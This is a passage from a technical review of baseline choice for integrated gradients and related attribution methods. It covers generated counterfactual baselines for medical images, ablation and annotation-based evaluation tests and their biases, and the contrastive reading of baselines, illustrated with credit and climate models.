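The proposition also takes $x^*$ as given. In the two-pixel model, whose input is $(0, 1)$, lightening the object gives the white image $(1, 1)$, and darkening the background gives the black image $(0, 0)$. Each changes a single pixel and brings the output to 0, so each meets the definition of an ideal counterfactual. With the white baseline, only the object receives attribution, and with the black baseline, only the background does. Whichever baseline is taken as the ideal, the proposition bounds the other's error by $\sqrt{2}$, which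 is exactly the distance between the two maps.

Geiger and colleagues also tested the link between distance and error on brain scans. They added a tumour-shaped object to half of a set of healthy scans and trained a classifier to detect it, so the untouched scan was an exact counterfactual. As they moved the baseline from that scan, through generated approximations, to an image of zeros, the maps gradually got worse. This is good evidence for a case where the right counterfactual is known, but part of the result was certain in advance, because no attribution can fall outside the added object when the untouched scan is the baseline.

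### Two ways to generate a healthy version

The 2025 version of the paper uses a variational autoencoder (VAE). Its encoder compresses an image into a latent code, a much shorter list of numbers, and its decoder turns the code back into an image. To find a baseline, a program:

1. encodes the diseased image;
2. decodes the current code and runs the classifier on the result;
3. adjusts the code to raise the probability of the healthy class;
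4. repeats steps 2 and 3 until that probability reaches 99%, for up to 50 rounds.

This procedure only loosely follows the definition. A prediction of 99% healthy strongly favors one class, so it is neutral only in the sense that the disease score is near zero. The search formula includes a penalty for moving away from the input, but Geiger and colleagues set its weight to zero and rely instead on starting the search close to the input and stopping early.

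A later revision adds a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images when given a class label. The program adds noise to the patient's image, then removes it step by step while steering towards the label "healthy", without using the classifier. More noise allows larger changes to the image but preserves less of the patient's anatomy. Geiger and colleagues set the noise strength to 0.7 for manometry and brain scans and 0.2 for X-rays.

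The last step blends the result with the input image, keeping strong changes and moving weakly changed regions back towards the input. This removes stray edits, but it also shrinks the attributions in those regions regardless of how the classifier uses them, so the attribution map looks cleaner partly because of the blending.

Training a VAE took 28 to 65 minutes on one graphics processor, and training a diffusion model took 11 to 41 hours. After that, generating a baseline took at most about 2.5 seconds on average.

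### Results on three medical datasets

Geiger and colleagues trained one classifier for each of three datasets: manometry recordings, chest X-rays with and without a pneumothorax (air around the lung, which can appear as a dark region), and brain MRI scans with and without tumours (most of which were bright). They explained only diseased images that the classifier got right and that had an outline of the diseased region, which left 80 recordings, 263 X-rays and 277 scans.

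Their overlap score, the AUC-ROC, is the probability that a random pixel inside the outline gets a higher attribution than a random pixel outside it. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect map scores 1. They also measured the share of all attribution that falls outside the outline, where lower is better. These are the results with the VAE:

| Baseline | Overlap, manometry | Overlap, X-ray | Overlap, MRI | Share outside, X-ray | Share outside, MRI |
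|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| Ones | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Blurred input | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Uniform noise | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| EG, 50 training images | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| One counterfactual | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| EG, 50 counterfactuals | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.61 |

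On manometry, a single counterfactual put 73% of its attribution outside the region that specialists had marked, compared with 82% for EG over training images, 85% for zeros, 88% for ones, 89% for blur and 91% for noise. The counterfactual's advantage is clearest here, as expected from the argument about missing signals, but even its map put most of the attribution outside the marked region.

On the other two datasets, a plain colour did about as well on overlap. A white baseline (all ones) scored highest on X-rays, where the disease is dark, and a black baseline (all zeros) came within 0.01 of the best score on MRI, where tumours are bright. This fits the factor $x_i - x'_i$, which gives the disease more weight when the baseline's colour is far from the disease's. Someone who knows whether a disease looks dark or bright could get most of the benefit on these two datasets without a generator,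 but the counterfactual has the advantage of using the same method in both cases.

The X-ray results may be weak because the counterfactuals were still far from healthy images. Geiger and colleagues used the classifier's internal features to measure how far groups of images lie from real healthy ones. For X-rays, the distance was 414 for diseased images, 388 for VAE counterfactuals and 21 between two groups of healthy images. The VAE therefore closed only about 7% of the gap, compared with 60% for manometry and 78% for MRI. The diffusion model closed 17% for X-rays, 45% for manometry and 35% for MRI.

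The generators changed pixels inside the outline 1.7 to 5.4 times as much as pixels outside it. Geiger and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign of good counterfactuals. But larger changes inside the outline also raise the overlap score directly, even for a classifier that relies on something else, because they make the factors $x_i - x'_i$ larger there.

The revised paper tests how much the gradients contribute by using only the difference $x - x'$ between the image and its counterfactual as the map. These maps did significantly worse than IG with the same counterfactuals on almost every measure, except for a precision-recall score on manometry. Generated images tend to differ slightly from the original everywhere, and the gradients give little weight to differences that barely affect the classifier. This comparison is the best evidence that the IG maps don't just show the generator's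 edits. A harder test would keep the baselines and replace the classifier with an untrained one, to see how much of the overlap remains.

In the revision, Geiger and colleagues also tested real healthy images as baselines, using the average image, one random image, and EG over 50 images. All three did consistently worse than the generated counterfactuals. A sampled healthy image lacks the disease, but it also shows a different patient.

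The 2025 version also reported ablation tests, in which counterfactuals were among the best baselines. The revision no longer uses these tests as evidence, because their results depended on the values that replaced the removed pixels and a reference map confined to the diseased region often scored poorly.

### Why A and not B

In medicine, "healthy" is the obvious alternative to a disease, but with ten digits or a thousand kinds of object there is no obvious alternative, so the user has to choose one. *GANMEX* generates a baseline from the class the user chooses, so the map addresses why the image is classified as A and not B. Apples and oranges are both round, so an explanation of "apple" might highlight the shape, while an explanation of "apple and not orange" should highlight the colour.

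A simpler approach would be to keep a black baseline and compute attributions for the difference between the two class scores. *GANMEX* explains why this changes the map so little. As a photograph of an apple fades to black, the score for "orange" probably stays near zero throughout. Its attributions are then near zero too, so subtracting them leaves the ordinary map for "apple" almost unchanged.

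The ideal baseline is the closest realistic image that the classifier assigns to the target class $t$:

$$B_t(x) = \arg\min_{\tilde{x}} \left( \lVert x - \tilde{x} \rVert - \log R(\tilde{x}) - \log S_t(\tilde{x}) \right)$$

Here $R(\tilde{x})$ is the probability that the image is realistic and $S_t(\tilde{x})$ is the classifier's probability for class $t$. These conditions are the same as those of semantic missingness, except that "belongs to class B" replaces "near neutral". GANMEX approximates the solution with a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator makes images and a second network is trained to distinguish them from real ones. It builds on StarGAN, which turns images of one class into another and normally trains its own classifier. GANMEX replaces that classifier with the one the user wants to explain, and adds a penalty on distance from the input.

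For a handwritten 0 and the target class 6, the generator keeps the C-shaped left side, erases the top right and closes the lower loop. The map then marks these changes. The closest 6 in the training set tends to differ in many other strokes. For house numbers, the average distance from the input was 3.4 for GANMEX baselines and 5.9 for the nearest training image of the target class.

The distance penalty was essential. In a version of MNIST with digits coloured at random, regardless of label, leaving out the penalty often gave a red digit a baseline of another colour. The map would then have included a colour change that the user hadn't asked about.

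To measure accuracy, the researchers pasted a pizza or a stop sign onto a bedroom or a bamboo forest and treated the four combinations as classes. If two classes share a scene, the attribution should fall on the object, and if they share an object, it should fall on the scene. The score is the average attribution per pixel in the shared area divided by the average in the area that differs. Lower is better, and a score of 1 means both areas receive the same average attribution.

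| Baseline | Only the object differs | Only the scene differs |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.711 | 2.440 |
| Nearest training image of the target class | 0.850 | 1.254 |
| EG over the target class | 0.610 | 1.074 |
| GANMEX | 0.459 | 1.027 |

GANMEX did best in both columns, but when only the scene differed, its maps gave the shared object slightly more attribution per pixel than the scene. Its lead over EG is much smaller than its lead over zeros, so most of the improvement over a black baseline comes from using the target class at all.

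The method needs many training images per class, and the experiments used at most ten classes. How to scale it to many classes remained an open question.

### Paths through the generator's own space

Even with a realistic baseline, the images on the path from it to the input are pixel blends. In *medXGAN*, Dravid, Schiffers and colleagues (2022) avoid this by moving through the latent space of a GAN. They train the GAN with one code for anatomy and another for disease. Setting the disease code to zero gives the healthy version of the image, and raising it gradually makes the disease appear. Their method, Latent Integrated Gradients, averages the classifier's gradients over these generated images and multiplies the average by the difference between the first and last images.

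This path usually curves in pixel space, and multiplying by a single overall difference ignores the curve, so the attributions are no longer guaranteed to sum to the change in output. Geiger and colleagues also object that every image on the path, including the one that stands in for the patient's scan, comes from the generator, so the original scan never enters the calculation. When they adapted the method to their VAE, it did worse than their own baselines, though the result might differ with the GAN the method was designed for.

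### Can a generated baseline be trusted?

Any bias in how a generator depicts healthy lungs or sixes can enter the map. *GANMEX* argues that when earlier work used ready-made networks to fill in masked parts of an image, the maps reflected the filling network more than the classifier. Geiger and colleagues accept that a counterfactual is an artificial image that nobody has validated, but they treat it only as a more plausible reference than black or noise, not as the truth.

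Their comparison with plain difference maps supports this reply in part. If the generator brightens a rib for no reason and the classifier doesn't respond to ribs, the gradient keeps the IG attribution small. But the gradient can't make up for a change the generator failed to make, as with the hospital marker.

Letting the classifier guide the generator should help with missing edits, since the search continues until the score changes. But the search could find an adversarial change, one that fools the classifier without removing the disease. The decoder gives some protection because it can produce only images similar to those it learned from, and it is reassuring that the VAE's changes are concentrated inside the diseased region. The distances to healthy images are weaker evidence because they use features of the same classifier that guided the search, so a change that fooled the classifier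 could also shorten the distance.

The medXGAN results show that a generator can adapt closely to a classifier. The COVID-19 classifier labelled 75% of real X-rays correctly, but its output matched the intended label on 93.7% of generated ones. For brain tumours the figures were 85.2% and 99.2%. Dravid and colleagues present this as proof that the generator has captured what the classifier learned, and they may be right. The results also mean that the generated images are unusually easy for the classifier, and may exaggerate the features it uses.

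Geiger and colleagues' diffusion model avoids the circularity by not using the classifier. *GANMEX* reports a possible problem with this approach. A similar GAN trained without the classifier produced baselines that looked much the same. But when the classifier's weights were replaced with random numbers, layer by layer, the maps made with those baselines barely changed, so they revealed little about this particular classifier. The maps made with GANMEX baselines did change, but so did the baselines, and a new baseline alone is enough to change a map. The test therefore shows that the classifier affects the GANMEX maps, not that the maps are accurate.

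A generator that doesn't use the classifier may leave in the image the shortcuts that the classifier relies on. If the classifier still predicts the disease from the baseline, the generator has missed something. A generator guided by the classifier may exploit the classifier's weaknesses, changing the prediction without removing the disease. The change may be adversarial if a second, separately trained classifier still predicts the disease when the first doesn't.

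These checks don't help choose between counterfactuals that all pass. *Global Counterfactual Directions* finds many counterfactuals in the latent space of a diffusion-based autoencoder. It needs one image and the classifier's outputs to identify directions that can flip decisions across a whole dataset. One direction is the steepest route to another decision, and others, at right angles to one another, give more varied counterfactuals for the same image. Each counterfactual would serve as a realistic baseline and produce its own map.

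Geiger and colleagues' EG variant averages over 50 counterfactuals, which is the closest their work comes to dealing with the choice among them. They suggest that averaging smooths out the flaws of individual counterfactuals. But the VAE draws all 50 from around a single solution, so they are variations on one change and leave out other changes that would also undo the prediction. Averaging over changes that really differ would hide the fact that each is enough on its own. In the two-pixel model, either lightening the object or darkening the background would undo the prediction, but averaging the maps for the white and black baselines gives each pixel 0.5.

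## Tests that compare baselines

Every baseline has a rationale and a weakness, so researchers have looked for a way to measure which one gives the most accurate attribution map. Nobody knows the correct attributions for an ordinary photograph, so the measurements are indirect. Most tests either overwrite highly ranked pixels and record how far the network's output falls, or compare the map with the region a person marked as the object. Both approaches rely on assumptions about how to represent missing pixels or which pixels are relevant, and these can favour one baseline from the start.

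### The Distill ablation tests

In January 2020, *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* reported ablation tests on 1,000 correctly classified images. For each image, a program ranked the pixels with every baseline the article discusses, and also at random as a control. It then replaced a growing share of the pixels, highest-ranked first, with either the mean or values from a blurred copy of the image ($\sigma = 20$), and recorded the logit of the true class as a fraction of its original value.

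Training images and uniform noise did better than most other baselines. The blurred baseline did equally well when the fill was also blur.

Every method got 500 samples. The Distill article questions whether an equal budget is fair, because averages over random baselines converge more slowly than integrated gradients (IG) with a fixed baseline. Slow convergence adds noise to a ranking, which should lower the scores of the training-image and uniform-noise baselines, so their lead is more convincing.

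A bigger problem is that the pixels around an overwritten pixel still show roughly what was there. The article therefore includes a second test that overwrites a whole box, centred on the map's centre of mass (the average position of its pixels, weighted by attribution). In this test all the baselines did about the same, and only slightly better than random noise.

The article suggests that this is because objects in photographs tend to be in the middle, as does the centre of mass of a random map. A rough calculation supports this. If a map consists of independent positive random values, its centre of mass typically lies within about a third of a pixel of the image's centre, whatever the image's size. The random control therefore overwrote almost the same central box every time, and in most photographs that box covers part of the object.

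The box test also reduces a whole map to one point, its centre of mass. If a photograph shows a bird on either side and the map highlights both, that point falls on the empty sky between them, so an accurate map gets a poor result.

### Why the fill favours a matching baseline

The two-pixel model, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_2 - x_1$ at the input $(0, 1)$, shows the problem with ranking baselines this way. The black baseline gives all the attribution to the bright background pixel, and the white baseline gives it all to the dark object pixel. Suppose the test overwrites only the pixel with the highest attribution in each map. The output starts at 1, and a lower output after overwriting counts as better.

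| Fill | Output after overwriting the black map's top pixel | Output after overwriting the white map's top pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 | 1 |
| White | 1 | 0 |
| Mid-grey | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With a black fill, the black baseline gets a perfect result and the white one fails completely, because filling a black pixel with black changes nothing. A white fill reverses the results. The model uses both pixels equally, so neither map should score higher.

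The same happens in any linear model. If a program overwrites a set $S$ of pixels with fill values $r_i$, the output falls by

$$\sum_{i \in S} w_i (x_i - r_i)$$

Each term is the IG attribution of pixel $i$ with $r$ as the baseline. Ranking pixels by these attributions therefore produces the largest possible drop for any number of replaced pixels, so no other baseline can score higher on this test. This holds only loosely for a deep network, because the test replaces pixels group by group while IG blends them all with the baseline at once.

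This casts doubt on the Distill ranking. The blurred baseline did best with the blurred fill, as expected from the formula. The two winning baselines may also have benefited from the mean fill, because in a linear model one is equivalent to the mean image and the other to mid-grey, which is close to the mean colour of ImageNet. Their good results with the blurred fill are some evidence against this explanation, but a wide blur also pulls black and white pixels towards intermediate colours. A black or white fill would have been a harder test. The article leaves it to later work to test whether uniform noise would do better with a noise fill, and training images with a fill of other photographs.

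### The path can change the winner

*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* reports ResNet-18 results for plain IG and two other paths from the baseline to the photograph. The score, DiffID, is the network's average confidence during an insertion test minus its average confidence during a deletion test, so higher is better.

Plain IG follows a straight line from the baseline to the image. Guided IG first moves the pixels with the smallest gradients. Spectral IG, the paper's own method, adds broad patterns before fine detail.

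| Path | Zero | Mean colour | Blurred input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line (plain IG) | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided IG | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral IG | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

Each path has a different best baseline, and the three baselines rank in the opposite order for Spectral IG and plain IG. A statement such as "blur is the best baseline" that is true for plain IG therefore doesn't hold for its variants. Switching from plain to Spectral IG with the zero baseline also raised the score more than any change of baseline did.

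DiffID is supposed to cancel distortions from modifying the image, but it doesn't cancel the advantage of a matching fill. In the two-pixel model with a black fill, the black map gives an output of 1 after inserting its top pixel and 0 after deleting it, a difference of 1. The white map gives 0 and 1, a difference of −1. With a white fill, the two scores swap. The paper doesn't state its fill for these tests, so readers can't tell how much of blur's lead over the other baselines comes from a matching fill.

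The colour of the zero baseline is also unclear. The paper calls it a black image, but its code creates an array of zeros in the network's encoding. If the program standardised the photographs first, the zero baseline was a brownish grey, and the mean baseline was probably each photograph's own mean colour.

The choice of output to explain matters almost as much as the choice of baseline. Explaining the logit instead of the probability lowered Spectral IG's DiffID by 0.129 on average across nine combinations of dataset and network. DiffID tracks the network's confidence, so a map that explains the probability matches the test more closely than one that explains the logit.

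### Agreement with human annotations

Comparing a map with a human annotation avoids the fill. Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021), in *Guided Integrated Gradients*, tested a black baseline, the average of a black and a white one, and the average of two random ones. They used 3,965 ImageNet images, 5,000 from the Open Images collection and 165 photographs of retinas. They scored the maps by AUC-ROC, as Geiger and colleagues did for the medical images. As a control, they scored an edge detector, which compares each pixel with its neighbours and doesn't use the network.

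| Images | IG, black | IG, black and white | IG, two random | Edge detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (Inception v2) | 0.655 | 0.667 | 0.689 | 0.610 |
| Open Images (ResNet) | 0.557 | 0.572 | 0.600 | 0.606 |
| Retinas (Inception v4) | 0.833 | 0.824 | 0.791 | 0.643 |

On both sets of everyday photographs, random baselines did best and the black baseline did worst. On retinal photographs, the order was reversed. One possible reason is that these photographs usually have a black border around the round image of the eye. A black baseline gives this border zero attribution, while a random one gives it some.

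The comparison also varies the number of baselines along with their type, because black is a single baseline and the others are averages of two. Some of the improvement on everyday photographs could therefore come from averaging alone. A fairer test would average two single-colour baselines drawn at random, or compare a single random image with a single black one.

The differences between baselines also depend on what happens to the attributions afterwards. When Kapishnikov and colleagues used XRAI to sum the attributions over regions, the lead of random baselines over black on Open Images grew from 0.043 to 0.116. On retinal images, black and white together became the best choice, at 0.810 against 0.793 for each of the others. Guided IG also changed the order. When its path could move any distance from the straight line, it did best with black and white on ImageNet and with black alone on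 Open Images.

On Open Images, the edge detector scored higher than IG did with any of the three baselines, even though its output contains no information about what the network uses. This casts doubt on judging maps by their agreement with annotations. Such agreement measures how well a map locates the object, and edges alone can do that fairly well.

In the two-pixel model, an annotator would mark only the dark object pixel. With the white baseline, 100% of the attribution would fall on that pixel, and with the black baseline, none would, even though the model relies on both pixels equally. This kind of test penalises a map for attributing the output to the background, even when the network uses the background.

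### Scenes in which the relevant object is known

Synthetic images give more control over what a network can use. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) used computer-generated scenes of three to ten coloured shapes on a grey surface. The network answers questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", so the relevant object in the same image changes with the question. The test used only the questions that the network answered correctly, which were 98.2% of the 39,761 simple questions.

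They scored each map in two ways. Mass accuracy is the share of the total attribution that falls on the object in question. Rank accuracy is the share of the $K$ highest-ranked pixels that lie on that object, where $K$ is the number of pixels it covers.

With a zero baseline, which was black in this test, IG scored 0.27 on both measures. With the mean colour of the training images, it scored 0.71 on mass and 0.53 on rank, and with the mean image it scored nearly as high. These maps had little numerical error, because Arras and colleagues used up to 30,000 steps and dropped any map whose attributions missed the required total by 1% or more.

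The gap in mass accuracy between the black and mean-colour baselines is large enough to change how IG ranks against other methods. IG had the third-highest score of all the methods tested with the mean colour, but with black it would have come well below the gradient multiplied by the input, which scored 0.43.

But the scenes have a grey background, and the mean colour is also grey. With the mean colour as the baseline, baseline-colour blindness removes most of the background from the map, whether or not the network uses it. Arras and colleagues note the same effect for the gradient multiplied by the input. They expect that centring the colours on zero would have improved that method's score, because the background would then have been close to zero. Their test shows that baseline-colour blindness helps when the baseline matches something irrelevant. If the background had been black, the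 black baseline would have had this advantage.

Some of the mean baseline's success comes from the network. With this baseline, 97% of the attribution fell on objects of any kind and 71% on the object the question was about. A uniform grey baseline contains no information about which object that is, so the focus on it must have come from the gradients.

The mass scores probably also overstate the contrast in the original maps. The researchers tried ten ways of combining the colour channels and reported the best results, which for mass accuracy came from methods that squared the attributions. If an object pixel has an attribution of 0.3 and a background pixel has 0.1, the object's share is 75% before squaring and 90% after. Rank accuracy depends only on how the pixels rank by attribution, so its scores of 0.27 and 0.53 are safer to compare.

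The test assumes that the network relies on the pixels inside the outlines. To check this, Arras and colleagues repeated the test with questions about colour, which can be answered only from the object itself. IG's scores hardly changed, at 0.70 and 0.54. Arras and colleagues concede that the outlines exclude shadows, which could help the network to recognise a shape.

A benchmark can also use a model simple enough that you can derive the correct attributions from its formula. *XAI-Units* (2025) does this, but it calculates them relative to a baseline, which is zero unless stated otherwise. Such a benchmark can test whether a method computes the correct attributions for a given baseline, but it can't rank baselines, because each one has its own correct answer.

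### Uniform noise fails on tables

The good results for random baselines on photographs don't extend to tabular data. *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions* compared six kinds of baseline on five datasets, which covered phone-style motion sensor readings, credit card fraud, crime rates, spam and reoffending. Haug and colleagues computed attributions with IG and three related methods, replaced the top-ranked features with random noise, and measured how far the F1 score, which combines a classifier's precision and recall, fell.

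No baseline was best in every test. Constant values, blur, Gaussian noise around the input and averages over training data were all competitive. Uniform noise and the maximum-distance baseline often did little or no better than a random ranking.

The paper suggests that uniform noise poorly imitates the varied columns in a table. Outliers make this worse. If a few card payments are a hundred times larger than the rest, a number drawn uniformly between the smallest and largest payment is nearly always bigger than a typical one. Pixel values have a fixed range and photographs use most of it, so uniform noise is a much less strange baseline for images.

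The paper's constant and blurred baselines gave almost identical results. Table columns have no natural order, so the researchers averaged the blur over 1,000 random column orders, which pulls each value towards a common average. On the fraud data, the baselines showed no difference. The models were shallow, and the network used for IG had one hidden layer, so these results are weak evidence about deep image classifiers. They do show that a ranking of baselines on one kind of data shouldn't determine the default baseline for another.

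### Retraining after ablation

An ablated photograph contains patches that the network never saw in training, so its output may fall because the image looks strange and not because evidence is missing. Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy called remove and retrain, or ROAR, in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). It works as follows:

1. A program ranks the pixels of every training and test image by attribution.
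2. It overwrites the top share of them, usually with the mean colour.
3. It trains a new network on the altered images and measures its accuracy on the altered test images.

The researchers repeat the training five times for each method and each share of pixels. If accuracy falls further than it does with a random ranking, the map highlights pixels that carry information about the class. In a check on artificial data, accuracy stayed level, as it should have, until the share of features removed reached 75% and the program began to remove informative ones.

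Retraining makes the fill matter less, because the new network can learn to ignore it. But the shape of the overwritten area can still reveal the class. If a map marks exactly the strokes of a handwritten 3, overwriting them with grey leaves a readable grey 3. A variant called ROAD skips retraining and uses replacement values that make the overwritten area harder to detect.

More fundamentally, ROAR tests a different network from the one the map explains. The Distill article gives the example of a dataset with two highly correlated features and a model that uses only the first. An accurate map assigns all the importance to that feature. When ROAR removes it and retrains the model, the new model uses the second feature and does about as well, so the accurate map looks worthless. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until all the redundant features are removed.

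On CIFAR-10, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found that accuracy didn't drop until 70% of the pixels had been removed in the order IG ranked them. Those pixels could still have mattered to the original network, because photographs contain many redundant pixels. IG maps tend to be speckled, so removing the top pixels leaves many of their neighbours in place, with nearly the same values.

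Smooth maps avoid this because they remove whole patches. The same study suggests that smoothness may explain why two rival methods did slightly better than its own. When its own maps were smoothed, their results became similar to those of the rival methods. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports a persistent bias towards blurry maps in ROAR and ROAD. A baseline could therefore score better because its maps are smoother, even if they describe the network less accurately.

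These studies compared attribution methods, not baselines for IG. Extending them to baselines would take a lot of computation, since testing six baselines at five shares of pixels, with five repetitions each, would require training 150 networks.

### Random weights and good-looking maps

A test that takes less computation is to replace the network's weights with random numbers and see whether the attribution map changes. The GANMEX experiments used this test, which Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed in 2018 along with a version that retrains the network on shuffled labels.

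For IG, part of the map always remains after this change, because $x_i - x'_i$ doesn't depend on the weights. A researcher could use the check to measure how much of a map comes from the baseline alone.

An unchanged map isn't necessarily wrong, however. The Distill article demonstrates this with a version of MNIST in which noise is scattered across every digit image and the intensity of the noise encodes the label. Expected gradients (EG) produced maps that looked the same for a trained network with over 99% accuracy and for an untrained one. The trained network had learned to infer the label from the noise, so a scattered map was the right explanation for it, yet the resemblance would have counted against EG in the check. The data was designed to produce this result, and the check is normally run on unaltered images, but nobody knows what the correct map looks like for those.

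Another altered MNIST dataset from the article shows the danger of judging maps by eye. Here the brightness of a patch in the top left corner encodes the label $y$:

$$255 \times \frac{y}{9}$$

The patch is black for a 0, white for a 9 and some shade of grey for the other digits. A network trained on these images also reached over 99% accuracy. The article compares two maps for this network, the first from an edge detector with some smoothing and the second from EG over the training images. The first neatly outlines the digit, while the second highlights the corner. Removing the patch from the test images showed that the network relied heavily on the corner, although most people would prefer the first map.

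A larger user study wouldn't solve this problem, because it would only measure more precisely which part of the image people think ought to matter.

The corner patch would also make a good test of baselines, because the experimenter knows where the evidence is. A black baseline must give the patch zero attribution for a 0, since the patch is black, but can give it full credit for a 9. The network gets the label from the patch in both images, so a user who compared the two maps would wrongly conclude that it used the patch only for the 9. EG can credit the patch for both digits because most training images have a corner of a different brightness.

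### Which results hold up

The best-supported result is that plain IG with a single black baseline does poorly on everyday photographs. It agreed least with human annotations on ImageNet and Open Images, and an all-zeros baseline came last on DiffID, although those zeros may not have been black. EG over training images also beat it in the insertion and deletion tests by Yang and colleagues. These tests have different flaws, and the comparison with human annotations doesn't replace any pixels, so a match between the baseline and the fill can't explain all of the results. The CLEVR-XAI result agrees, but the grey surface makes it weaker support.

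This result doesn't hold for every kind of image or every method. Black was the best baseline for plain IG on retinal images, and it nearly matched the best baseline on brain scans with bright tumours. Guided IG and Spectral IG can also do best with a black or all-zero baseline.

The ranking of the other baselines changes from test to test. Blur scored highest on DiffID with an unknown fill, but in the Distill tests it matched the leaders only when the fill was also blur, and it did worse than black on the brain scans. Uniform noise did well on photographs but badly on tables. The background in CLEVR-XAI favoured the mean colour. The gains reported for weighted integrated gradients and FRInGe are no more reliable, because both methods share features with the tests used to score them.

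A more informative experiment would test every baseline with every fill on the same images and report separately the pairs where the two are the same. If a baseline did well with fills unlike itself, that would be good evidence that it ranks pixels better. Such a baseline may not exist, because in a linear model the best ranking for each fill comes from using that fill as the baseline.

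## Does the baseline state the question being asked?

Ablation tests can't identify a best baseline, partly because each fill favours the baseline that matches it. One explanation is that there is no best baseline to find, because different baselines answer different questions. The argument for this view, the contrastive argument, has four steps:

1. The attributions from integrated gradients (IG) add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, so they divide up the difference between two outputs.
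2. A different baseline $x'$ sets a different difference to divide.
3. An attribution map therefore explains why the model gave this output and not that one.
4. Neither the model nor the photograph determines $x'$, so a person has to choose the comparison.

The first two steps follow from completeness. The third is an interpretation, because numbers that add up to a difference don't necessarily explain it.

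### Explanations as comparisons

Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, support the third step with research from psychology. When an outcome surprises people, they explain it by comparing it with one or more normal outcomes. Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller's norm theory holds that an event brings its own normal alternatives to mind, so what counts as normal depends on the event and on who is asking. For example, if software grades a student's work B+, Merrick and Taly would explain the grade by comparing the work with submissions graded A-, the next grade up, rather than with all submissions.

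The Shapley values for a whole reference distribution are provably the average of the Shapley values for each single reference. Expected gradients (EG) takes the same kind of average, so both methods combine comparisons with many references.

In one example, Merrick and Taly use a model that estimates a borrower's risk of default. The model gave a high-income applicant a score of 0.28, which was too high to get a loan. They explained this score by comparing the applicant first with all applicants and then with only those who were accepted.

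| | Against all applications | Against accepted applications |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score of the references | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Recently opened accounts | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Address | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Debt relative to income | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Credit score | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Income | 0.00 | 0.02 |

Recently opened accounts matter most in both columns. But the last three features, which receive no attribution in the first column, account for about 30% of the difference in the second. An applicant who wants to know why others got a loan needs the second column.

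*Rational Shapley Values* (2021) likewise assumes that people who ask for an explanation have a contrasting outcome in mind, but it calls the reference distribution the trickiest part to settle. Naming an outcome such as "accepted" doesn't settle it, because many different applications share that outcome.

### One temperature map, four baselines

Climate research is a clear example because its baselines have a physical meaning. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, used 80 simulations of the climate from 1850 to 2100. They trained a small network to predict a year's global mean temperature, averaged over all the simulations, from one simulation's temperature map for that year. The averaging removes most natural variation, so the network has to pick out the warming caused by outside influences such as greenhouse gases.

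For one simulated map of 2022, the network predicted 15.4 °C. Mamalakis and colleagues explained this prediction with four baselines.

| Baseline map | Output on the baseline | Difference to divide | Regions with the most attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | about 0 °C | 15.4 °C | Between 55°S and 55°N, parts of Antarctica |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1 °C | 1.3 °C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |
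| The year 2025 | 15.7 °C | −0.3 °C | Northern Pacific, Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18 °C | −2.6 °C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |

The second row shows which regions made 2022 warmer than the late nineteenth century, and the fourth shows which regions made it cooler than the end of this century. A climate scientist might ask either question.

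The first row is harder to interpret. Mamalakis and colleagues conclude that the network has learned that heat stored in the tropics and subtropics keeps the planet above 0 °C. But the factor $x_i - x'_i$ gives warmer places larger attributions even when the slopes are equal, so a place at 27 °C gets 27 times the attribution of a place at 1 °C. If the temperatures were in kelvin, an array of zeros would represent absolute zero and produce a different map.

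The 2025 baseline is more informative. That year's map has a strong pattern in the tropical Pacific from the El Niño–Southern Oscillation, a natural climate cycle, yet the region gets little attribution. Baseline-colour blindness can't explain this, because the input and the baseline differ a lot there. The network's average slopes must be small or cancel, which suggests that it has learned to ignore the cycle. A user can test whether a network ignores a feature by choosing a baseline that differs from the input in that feature.

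Mamalakis and colleagues limit their argument to models that predict a quantity, but their reason for excluding classifiers isn't convincing. They think one uninformative baseline is enough for a classifier because its classes already supply the alternatives. However, the label "killer whale" has 999 alternatives in ImageNet, and *GANMEX* showed that the map depends on which one the user picks. There is also more than one uninformative image. In the two-pixel model, every uniform baseline of brightness $c$ is neutral but gives attributions of $(c, 1 - c)$.

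### A system with known equations

Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, tested the idea on Lorenz-63, a chaotic system of three equations whose solutions trace a two-lobed butterfly shape. They trained a network to forecast the system's state a short time ahead, then explained its forecasts with several methods. Because the equations are known, they could also compute the gradient and IG for the real system and compare the network's results with those.

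Each method agreed best with the reference built from its own formula. Except for one variant, the sizes of the scores correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with the matching reference and at 0.19 to 0.33 with a mismatched one. A gradient map and an IG map can therefore disagree even if both are accurate, because they measure different things.

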